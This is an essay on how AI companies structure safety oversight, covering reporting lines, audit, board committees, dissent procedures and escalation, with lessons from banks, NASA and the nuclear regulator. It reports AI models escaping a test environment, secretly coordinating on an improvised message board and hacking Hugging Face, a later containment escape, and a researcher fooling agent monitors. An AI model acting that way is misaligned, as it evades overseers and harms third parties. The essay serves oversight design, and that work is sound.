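If the head of safety at an AI company reports to the vice president of research, the vice president decides how many evaluators the head can hire, how much computing power they get, what the head earns and whether the head keeps the job. The vice president probably also approves the slides that go to the board. Those slides can become misleading through editing, even if nobody lies. After two rounds of edits, a finding that a model "needs two more weeks of testing" can become "testing is continuing".

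At many companies, the head of safety reports mainly to an executive but also has a reporting line to a board committee, often shown as a dotted line on the organization chart. A dotted line usually gives the head of safety access to directors but little else, because the executive still controls pay, budget and removal.

In the earlier example of the researcher with $2 million in unvested equity, a line to the board lowered the threshold for speaking up from $4.2 million to $1.05 million. If the board must also approve any dismissal, and this halves the chance of retaliation to 5%, the threshold falls to $550,000. The threshold is therefore nearly twice as high at a company that offers only access to the board as at one that offers both protections.

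### Three lines in an AI company

The three lines model divides risk work between the teams that take risks, a risk function that challenges them, and internal audit, which checks both. It spread quickly among banks after the 2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes where an AI company's teams would fit in this model.

| Line | Job | Teams at an AI company | Reports to |
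|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the models and manage their risks | Research and product teams | An executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist |
| Second | Help the first line with risk, monitor it and challenge it | Risk management, legal and compliance | A chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | Check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs | Internal audit | The board, usually through its audit committee |

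Few AI companies have a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risks across the whole company. Safety staff at AI companies also don't all belong to a single line of defense. Alignment researchers who help train a safer model do first-line work, while evaluators who dispute a research lead's claim that the model is safe do second-line work.

Schuett prefers not to give second-line duties to technical safety teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But a technology company's ordinary risk department deals mostly with lawsuits and reputation, and may be unable to judge a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge. So a frontier developer probably has to put at least some of its evaluators in the second line. Those evaluators should not report through the research department. A company cannot keep them separate if it puts one executive in charge of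 both safety and research, as OpenAI reportedly did in July 2026.

Internal audit gives the board a second source of information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that a chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. For example, the risk officer might report that a model failed 95 of 100 tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The auditor might add that the testers had three days instead of the promised ten and used an earlier version of the model. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings where staff discuss evaluation results, interview employees, and check whether the company follows its safety framework or only appears to.

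In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the three lines of defense model said their organization followed it. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say the second line, which handles risk management and compliance, is often too close to the people making money and lacks the expertise to challenge them. They also argue that spreading responsibility over three groups can leave nobody feeling responsible.

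Another criticism, especially relevant to AI companies, is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Suppose each line misses 20% of problems. If they work independently, only 0.8% of problems will get past all three. But if research teams keep 5% of problems out of the records that everyone relies on, almost 6% will get past all three, about seven times as many. A fourth line would barely help. Letting evaluators and auditors read the training logs and test results without asking the research team for them would help more.

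### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks provide the best evidence on independent risk functions, because the crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested many of them at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of the risk function at 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. Four of the index's six components cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average committee.

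Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had less tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk in the crisis years.

The researchers also looked at the longer period from 1995 to 2010, when the average loss on those worst days was 4.7%. The same difference in the index was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method, so the average loss would have been between 4.1% and 4.4%. That is a useful reduction, but a strong risk function did not make a bank safe.

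It is also uncertain how much of the reduction the risk function caused. A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and pay its risk officer well, so a well-paid officer could be a sign of the bank's caution without adding to it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that had suffered the largest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests a lasting difference in culture.

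To deal with that possibility, they compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of the bank's permanent traits. Banks still had lower tail risk when their risk function was stronger. But a bank that becomes more cautious after a bad year might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think that the risk function and changes in caution both matter and are very hard to separate, although their further tests suggest that changes in caution cannot explain the whole result.

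Their index measures a risk officer's status but not whom the officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. Putting the risk officer on the executive board, or having a risk committee, had no detectable effect on share returns.

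This finding bears most directly on how to design a reporting line, but it rests on very few banks. Of the 85 with detailed information, only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Share returns varied so much across the wider sample of 372 banks that the average for seven picked at random would typically differ from the average for all 372 by about 13 percentage points. The seven banks may also have been unusual in other ways, and Aebi and colleagues had no good statistical method for ruling that out.

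They also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. One explanation they offer is that boards had pushed executives to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Directors can be independent of the chief executive and still want a faster launch if their main concern is the share price, so it matters whom an AI company's directors represent as well as how well they know the management.

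### What happened when the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, provides a better test of cause because it made some banks create arrangements that others already had. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and that committee.

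*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses this natural experiment to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. It also compares banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. The paper measures risk by the volatility of a bank's shares and by tail risk.

Neither comparison showed that a risk committee reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that a chief risk officer increased it, and the second found no effect. Risk fell after the law passed, but it also fell at banks that had not needed to change. Banks did mention risk more often in their annual reports, which used the word an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

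One possible reason for an increase in risk is what sociologists call moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks because they believe someone else is managing those risks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer and attributed the increase to moral licensing. A research team might similarly become less careful once the company has a large safety department.

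In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found that banks did not become less risky when the law made them set up a risk committee. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law were less risky, especially when its members had more expertise in risk. The difference may come from the committees or from the kind of bank that wants one. During the crisis, banks with risk committees did no better than banks without them.

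The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees. The chairs said they monitored actively and did not simply approve management's proposals, and they stressed the value of direct access to senior risk staff. They also complained that regulatory tasks took up much of their time. Chairs are not neutral judges of their own committees' work, but the complaint about time is believable, and an AI company should avoid filling its safety committee's agenda with routine compliance.

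These studies are more consistent than they appear, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, whereas the Dodd-Frank studies measured the effect of requiring a bank to create a position or a committee. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing someone with a modest salary and no influence. A law that required AI companies to appoint a chief risk officer could have the same result unless it also covered the officer's budget, removal and access to the board.

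Many boards outside banking have no compliance committee. *Board Compliance* (2020), by John Armour, Brandon Garrett, Jeffrey Gordon and Geeyoung Min, found that few large American companies had one. Without one, the job usually falls to the audit committee, which already oversees the company's accounts.

### Why NASA's safety staff needed their own budget

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from orbit, but managers never obtained them. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

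The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organization depended for much of its money on the shuttle program, whose decisions it was supposed to question. A program manager who pays for safety work can reduce it by funding less analysis the next year, without ordering anyone to change a finding.

The investigators recommended that an independent technical authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver (permission to depart from a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or costs. The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

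NASA revised its first approach several times before settling on one in which technical authorities work at the same centers as the engineers who build spacecraft. Their funding comes from outside the project, and their appeals go outside it too. This lets them stay close to the work without depending on the project manager for money.

The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether this worked. NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, then flew 22 more without a loss before the program ended in 2011. Even if the danger had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. The case for a separate budget rests mainly on the investigators' account of how the old arrangement had weakened the safety staff.

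At an AI company, the equivalent of NASA's analysis budget is computing power as much as money. If a safety department reports to the board but has to ask the research department for computing power, its requests could be turned down as easily as those of OpenAI's Superalignment team were.

### Boards and councils at three AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, has the most direct power over releases. Staff first send their test results and planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that makes recommendations to executives, who can decide without waiting for them. The Safety and Security Committee can then demand further information, and the board can reverse the decision, according to passages of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,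 2025).

The committee also has some distance from the company's investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee's chair could attend the company's board meetings but would not be one of its directors. This gives the chair more distance than the rest of the committee, since nearly all of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board at the time.

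The weakness of OpenAI's safety committee is how it gets its information. OpenAI's framework does not mention an internal audit function, so most of what the committee sees comes through the executives whose decisions it reviews. The committee does use its power, since its chair, Zico Kolter, described in court two releases that it delayed. But it is unclear how many others it might have delayed if it had known more.

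Anthropic relies more on controlling who sits on its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, as Fortune reported in October 2026 after Anthropic filed to go public. On almost everything else, the seven cofounders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote.

As a result, investors who are angry about a delayed model cannot vote out the directors who supported the delay. This is an advantage, given Aebi and colleagues' findings about independent directors. But the arrangement also leaves much power with the founders, who own large stakes and still run the company. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

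The trust has less influence over any particular release. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to send the trustees its deployment decisions and the supporting reports before going ahead, but this did not give them a veto. If the trustees disagreed, their strongest response would be to change the board, which is slow and drastic compared with asking for two more weeks of testing. They may also never hear of a concern that executives left out of the report.

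In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by cofounder Shane Legg, studies the dangers of AI systems that match human abilities and recommends precautions.

Senior insiders know the technology and can get a project changed quickly, which part-time directors often can't. But both councils are part of management, so they are at most a second line of defense. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses. An evaluator's concern has to pass through more layers to reach the board there than at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the board has more other business to consider.

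### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, the median score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, followed by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, at 38%, and OpenAI, at 35%. Cohere scored lowest, at 7%.

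The table shows the scores of five large developers, in percent.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| People who can challenge management | 25 | 50 | 10 or less | 25 | 10 or less |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Board committee for risk | 25 | 90 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
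| Oversight body outside the board | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All risk governance | 49 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 12 |

No company has the full set of oversight roles and bodies. Anthropic scored high on having a risk officer because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer belongs to the first line or the second. OpenAI has a strong board committee but no internal audit to support it. Microsoft mentions internal audit, but its role may be only to check that staff follow procedures.

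A company that copied the best published provision on every point would score 75% on governance, so most of the gap comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already promised. Governance is therefore a more promising area for quick improvement than risk analysis, where the same company would score only 39%.

The scores measure documents, so a company with good internal practices but a short framework will do badly. Google DeepMind scored 12% partly because its framework does not describe Alphabet's internal audit department. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's second place. The ranking also describes the companies in 2025 better than it describes them now. The study's current text dates from after February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy, but it still rates the May 2025 version.

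### Whether independent staff learn less

The best argument against independence is that it can cut safety staff off from information. A researcher who notices something odd in a training run may mention it to an evaluator at the next desk but hesitate to tell someone who reports to the board. Product teams may also stop inviting an independent evaluator to early meetings.

Economists have found the same problem with boards. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modeled a chief executive who gets better advice by telling directors more, but also gives them more reason to interfere. A very tough board may therefore learn less than a friendlier one, and shareholders can do better with the friendlier one.

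Whether independence is worth its drawbacks depends on how many problems the evaluator hears about and what share of those the evaluator passes on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator inside the research team learns of 80% of serious problems but reports only half of them to anyone above the research lead, so the board could hear of 40%. An independent evaluator might learn of only 50% but report 90% of those, so the board could hear of 45%. But if colleagues became so guarded that the independent evaluator learned of fewer than 44% of problems, the board would be better off with the insider.

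A company can reduce this loss by giving evaluators a right to information. Much of what they need is in training logs, test results and the model itself, which they can access without relying on colleagues to confide in them. NASA's engineers could not obtain their own pictures of Columbia's wing, but an evaluator with permanent access to a new model can run the test directly. Informal knowledge remains hard to get, such as which shortcut a tired team took last week or which result nobody quite believes.

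Internal auditors face the same difficulty more acutely. Executives and researchers may find them annoying, and may resist them if they fear that an audit will expose their mistakes. Schuett also warns of the opposite danger, that senior managers will win auditors over informally and their formal independence will mean little. A company has to watch for both, because if nobody is ever annoyed by the auditors, they may have stopped looking for problems.

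### Embedded staff and a separate risk function

A company can get some benefits of both arrangements by splitting its safety staff. Some would work inside research and product teams, where they would hear about problems early and help fix them. Others would work in a separate risk function with its own head, budget and access to the models. In the example above, if the reports from the insider and the independent evaluator were unrelated, the board would hear of 67% of serious problems. The real figure would be lower, because both groups would tend to miss the same well-hidden problems, but it should still be higher than with either group alone.

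A company with 200 safety staff might place 140 in research and product teams, 50 in the risk function and 10 in internal audit. The research lead would direct the daily work of the 140 embedded staff and remain responsible for the model's risks. That should limit moral licensing, since the lead could not treat safety as another department's job. A panel from outside the product line would still decide the embedded staff's ratings and promotions, as proposed earlier.

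The embedded staff also need a clear rule on what they must report. If they had to report every mistake, colleagues would stop talking to them. A narrower duty, covering only evidence of severe danger and skipped tests that the safety framework requires, would let colleagues still discuss half-finished work with them. The risk function would repeat a sample of the embedded staff's tests, and nobody would certify a safeguard they had designed.

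The head of the risk function could report to the chief executive for daily business, which keeps them informed about the company's plans. A board committee would control the rest:

- **Appointment, pay and removal.** The committee would approve all three. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest paying the head on the same level as other top executives, and the problem with equity suggests paying in cash.
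- **Budget.** The committee would approve it for the whole year, with computing power stated as hours on named types of chip in each quarter. OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team had no such schedule.
- **Reports.** The head would write the risk report and send it to the committee. Executives could attach comments but not edit it, and internal auditors would compare a random sample of its statements with the original test results.
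- **Private meetings.** The committee would see the head at least once a quarter without other executives in the room. If the meetings are routine, asking for one does not look like an act of disloyalty.

The committee also needs at least one member who can read an evaluation report critically. Stulz and colleagues linked expertise on voluntary committees to lower risk. A director who cannot tell a strong test from a weak one will usually have to trust whoever presents most confidently.

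Under this design, running some tests twice uses chips that the research teams want, and the two groups of safety staff may argue about whose results are right. The separate group could also end up with little influence if the company sends its best people to the research teams. Directors could watch for this by comparing the two groups' pay, turnover and seniority once a year.

A startup with five safety staff cannot set up three lines of defense. It could still have one senior person whose budget and removal the board controls, and pay an outside firm to check that person's work. Schuett thinks outside auditors should supplement internal audit rather than replace it, because they may lack context, see the company only at intervals and have trouble accessing sensitive research. For a small company, an outside check once or twice a year is still much better than none, and the company can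 hire its first internal auditor before its models become powerful enough to need one.

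## From a raised concern to a decision

A board committee that controls the head of safety's pay and budget can still hear of a danger too late to act on it. In the last weeks before a launch, meetings about a concern can easily take up all the remaining time. An escalation path prevents this by specifying who must consider the concern, in what order and by when.

The evaluator puts the concern in writing, so nobody can soften it as it passes up to management. One named person has to decide, because when a concern goes to a whole department, people tend to leave it for somebody else. That person must answer in writing by a deadline and give reasons. If the answer is no, the evaluator can appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. Somebody can pause the work in the meantime, since winning an appeal after the launch achieves little. These parts depend on each other. A ten-day deadline,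 for example, is useless if the launch is in five days and nobody can delay it.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure for dissent

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the oldest and most detailed procedures of this kind. Suppose one of its engineers thinks a safety review understates a power plant's flood risk.

1. The engineer talks to colleagues and supervisors. The NRC expects these talks to settle most disagreements. It also has an open door policy for taking a concern to other managers.
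2. If the talks fail and the review is still a draft, the engineer can refuse to agree to it and explain why in writing, which the NRC calls a nonconcurrence. The managers responsible normally answer before they issue the document.
3. If the agency has already adopted the review, the engineer can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC lets both employees and contractors do this, on technical, legal or policy questions.
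4. A panel examines the filing. It normally includes someone from a list the engineer proposes. The panel interviews the engineer and writes a report.
5. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, reads the report and issues a written decision. The NRC (2023) also let their deputies do this, which should shorten the wait for a busy director.
6. The engineer can appeal to a more senior official.

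Letting the dissenting engineer propose a panel member is an easy way to make the review more credible. The engineer knows that at least one panelist understands the argument, and that panelist can't decide the case alone.

The nonconcurrence procedure gives many people a formal chance to object. *Fission Stories #194*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, describes an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft, and the group asks how free such staff feel to use the procedure.

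A panel that reviewed the NRC's dissent procedure in 2002 interviewed senior managers, people who had filed dissents and people who had judged them. It recommended an appeal step, measures to reduce fear of retaliation, and recognition for employees who file (NRC, 2002). The interviews could reveal fear but not how often managers retaliated. Still, if fear was a problem at a nuclear safety regulator, an AI company should not assume that a good procedure will remove it.

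Staff rarely use the procedure. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, put the number at about ten cases a year or fewer. The agency has fewer than 3,000 employees, so that is roughly one case a year for every 280 employees. At the same rate, an AI company with 4,000 employees would have about 14 cases a year. That is some reassurance for executives who expect many objections, although the number may be low partly because dissenting was slow and frightening.

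The NRC used to handle staff dissents slowly. It took 59 business days to resolve a nonconcurrence. Its target for a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, more than six months, and it sometimes missed that. In March 2026 it set new targets of 11 to 15 business days for nonconcurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. It now ranks each case by its importance for safety, checks whether it has already answered the same objection, and frees reviewers from their other work. King said reviewers used to handle dissents on top of their normal jobs. Freeing up reviewers is probably the easiest of these changes for an AI company to copy.

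Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were nonconcurrences, so they are weak evidence about the harder cases in which the agency has to reconsider a decision it has already made. The changes also came from a law and a presidential order meant to speed up licensing. Whoever ranks the cases can now give an awkward one less attention by calling it minor, although King insists that reviews will be just as thorough. An AI company that copies the ranking should let the person who raised a concern challenge how it was ranked.

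The procedure has another weakness as a template for AI companies, because a differing professional opinion contests a decision that is already in effect and normally stays in effect during the review. This may be tolerable for a reactor that has run safely for 30 years, but less so for a new AI model that millions of people could be using before the panel first meets.

### How AI companies decide

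OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a concern a fairly clear route to executives and the board once it reaches the Safety Advisory Group. Employees have less assurance that their concern will reach the group, because OpenAI's policy on raising concerns sets no deadline for safety matters and offers no appeal.

The Preparedness Framework also concentrates on release. Unless a model reaches the highest danger level, called Critical, the framework mainly requires safeguards to be in place before deployment. A research model the company never intends to release can therefore do a lot of damage without triggering a release decision.

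OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so evaluators can object earlier, when fewer people have promised the model to customers.

The company also wants these reviews to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a safety case, the people who want to proceed have to show that the model is safe, whereas in an ordinary launch meeting an evaluator has to show that it is dangerous. The evaluator can then dispute a specific claim, such as "the model cannot reach the internet from here". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September that structured safety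 documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

Google DeepMind adopted part of this idea earlier. Under the 2025 versions of its safety framework, a model that has reached a listed danger level goes on general release only after a governance body judges its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to some large-scale internal use. However, these bodies are the company's own management councils, so an evaluator who disagreed would be asking one group of executives to overrule another.

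Anthropic names the person responsible more clearly than either competitor does, so an evaluator at least knows whom to convince. But because its Responsible Scaling Officer both approves launches and receives most reports of broken rules, an evaluator whom the officer turns down needs another executive or a board member to take up the case.

The companies' published promises to stop work mostly concern what a model can do, with little about employees' warnings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has suitable protections. Such a commitment helps an evaluator whose tests show that a model has those capabilities, but not one who thinks the tests are bad. Companies can also drop these commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause.

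### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented case of a concern that did not lead to a decision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Copies of the models found ways to communicate on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test. About 1,200 copies used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

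OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with enough dates to reconstruct what people at the company knew.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the people who led the response in July |
| June 27 | Security responders traced an alert to the hacking test and found the models using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
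| July 5–6 | Responders found that models had taken control of a shared software server | They took the server offline and blocked the known routes |
| July 7 | The leaders of the response did not know of the board or its significance | The tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Nobody had connected the models to an attack | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
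| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | It stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI had noticed the behavior more than six weeks before the attack began. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but people had already seen the message board twice. What they knew did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident, so those leaders treated it as a security hole to close, unaware that models had been cooperating against their restrictions since May.

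Several people could probably have stopped the work. The team that saw the behavior in May could have, if it had known that the matter was serious and whom to tell. On June 27 the on-call staff gave advice, which suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, perhaps the people running the test. Somebody also allowed the tests to resume on July 7. If that person had needed agreement from everyone who had reported a problem with the test since May, someone would have mentioned the message board.

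Stopping one test on June 27 would have caused very little disruption, while the incident later delayed OpenAI's most important training by weeks. This is easier to see in hindsight. Models cheat on tests all the time, and a responder who stopped every run with odd behavior would soon be unpopular.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the attack. The company promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a much better default for someone deciding alone at night than the one on June 27, when staff apparently needed a reason to stop.

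Even a procedure as fast as the NRC's new one would not have prevented the attack, because twenty-one business days from June 27 would have ended in late July. Concerns about a model already running need an answer within hours, and a panel can settle the rest later.

This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent the embarrassing parts, but it did not identify the decision-makers or explain their reasoning in detail. METR could not supply these details because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. A second investigation could naturally examine the reported warning by two employees, months earlier, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly.

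### The pauses of August and September

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

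The next pause followed another escape. On September 20, a research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until October 1.

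The alert system had improved greatly since June. But if this alert counted as severe, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours sooner. Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed the machine had already stopped. A simple precaution is to require the person who acknowledges an alert to confirm that the run has ended, and to page a second person if they don't.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system fails. This deals with the problem from September, but it would have made no difference on June 27, because nobody decided to intervene that day.

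The two pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop valuable work in the middle of a race. OpenAI said the work behind the August slowdown came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". However, each pause followed an escape, and at least one of those escapes had become a public scandal. Neither pause shows that an evaluator with a worrying result but no incident could get even a short delay.

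### What outside evaluators can check

Someone outside the company can check whether the path from a raised concern to a decision works, provided the company lets them see enough. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on the terms of access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They spent six days there in total and received more than a thousand complete records of what individual models had done and reasoned.

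OpenAI also set the range of dates the investigators could study and could remove any nonpublic information from what they published. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its drafting choices. An outside evaluator holds no shares in the company, but the company can still withdraw the evaluator's access, which gives it some of the power that a manager has over safety staff.

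A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The board can demand evidence by law, while METR has asked for much of the same access by consent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, search the training data and interview staff. The interviews matter most for establishing who knew what, because a model's records can't show why a responder decided to let it run.

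Employee-level access can change an evaluator's conclusions. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors that watch its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and planning would have caught them almost immediately. An outsider who only read a description of the monitors would probably have learned neither fact.

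In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

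Evaluators' reasoning is more useful for a release decision than simple approval or disapproval. If they conclude that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, the company should not reuse that conclusion for a much more capable model. A board committee that saw only the words "low risk" would miss this limit. Evaluators should therefore send their reasoning directly to the committee, along with the material that the public can't see.

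None of these evaluators can stop a launch, but they can make an escalation path harder to ignore if the company shows them its log of concerns, with the deadlines and answers, and lets them publish how many deadlines it missed. The staff interviews have to be confidential, and OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo makes that difficult.

### One concern, with dates

In this invented example, a company plans to launch a model on Monday, March 15, 2027. Two weeks before the launch, an evaluator discovers that colleagues ran the biological weapons tests on an older version. The evaluator tries ten of the questions on the final version and gets three dangerous answers, compared with one from the older version.

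| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mon., March 1 | The evaluator enters a one-page concern in a log that executives can read but not change, and asks for a full retest, which takes three working days |
| Tue., March 2 | The risk function ranks the concern as severe, which gives the launch manager one day to answer |
| Wed., March 3 | The launch manager refuses in writing: the final version differs only in tone, and three answers out of ten could be chance |
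| Thu., March 4 | The evaluator appeals. The company cannot launch until the appeal ends, but all other work continues |
| Fri., March 5 – Tue., March 9 | A panel of three runs the full test. The final version gives 24 dangerous answers out of 100, the older one 9 |
| Wed., March 10 | The panel recommends a filter that blocks such answers, and a second test with the filter in place |
| Thu., March 11 | The chief executive accepts the filter but refuses the second test, in writing, to keep the launch date. The refusal goes automatically to the board's safety committee |
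| Fri., March 12 | The committee hears the evaluator and the chief executive by video and requires the test |
| Mon., March 15 – Wed., March 17 | The filtered model gives 2 dangerous answers out of 100 |
| Thu., March 18 | The company launches the model, three days late |
| Fri., June 18 | Someone outside the product line checks the evaluator's rating, pay and assignments |

The launch manager's refusal was reasonable. In a test of ten questions, the difference between three dangerous answers and one could easily be chance, and only the full test found a difference that was unlikely to be. The process worked because the manager had to answer quickly and a refusal was not final.

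The evaluator chose one panel member, the launch manager chose another, and the chair came from neither department. The refusal went to the board automatically, so the evaluator did not face the most frightening step, deciding whether to go over the chief executive's head.

If the full test had shown no difference, the panel would have closed the case on March 10 and the launch would have gone ahead on time, because the concern was raised two weeks early. If the evaluator had first received the final version on March 12, the same mistaken concern would have delayed the launch by several days. Much of the delay from escalating a concern therefore comes from giving evaluators the model late.

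### Delays, weak objections and leaks

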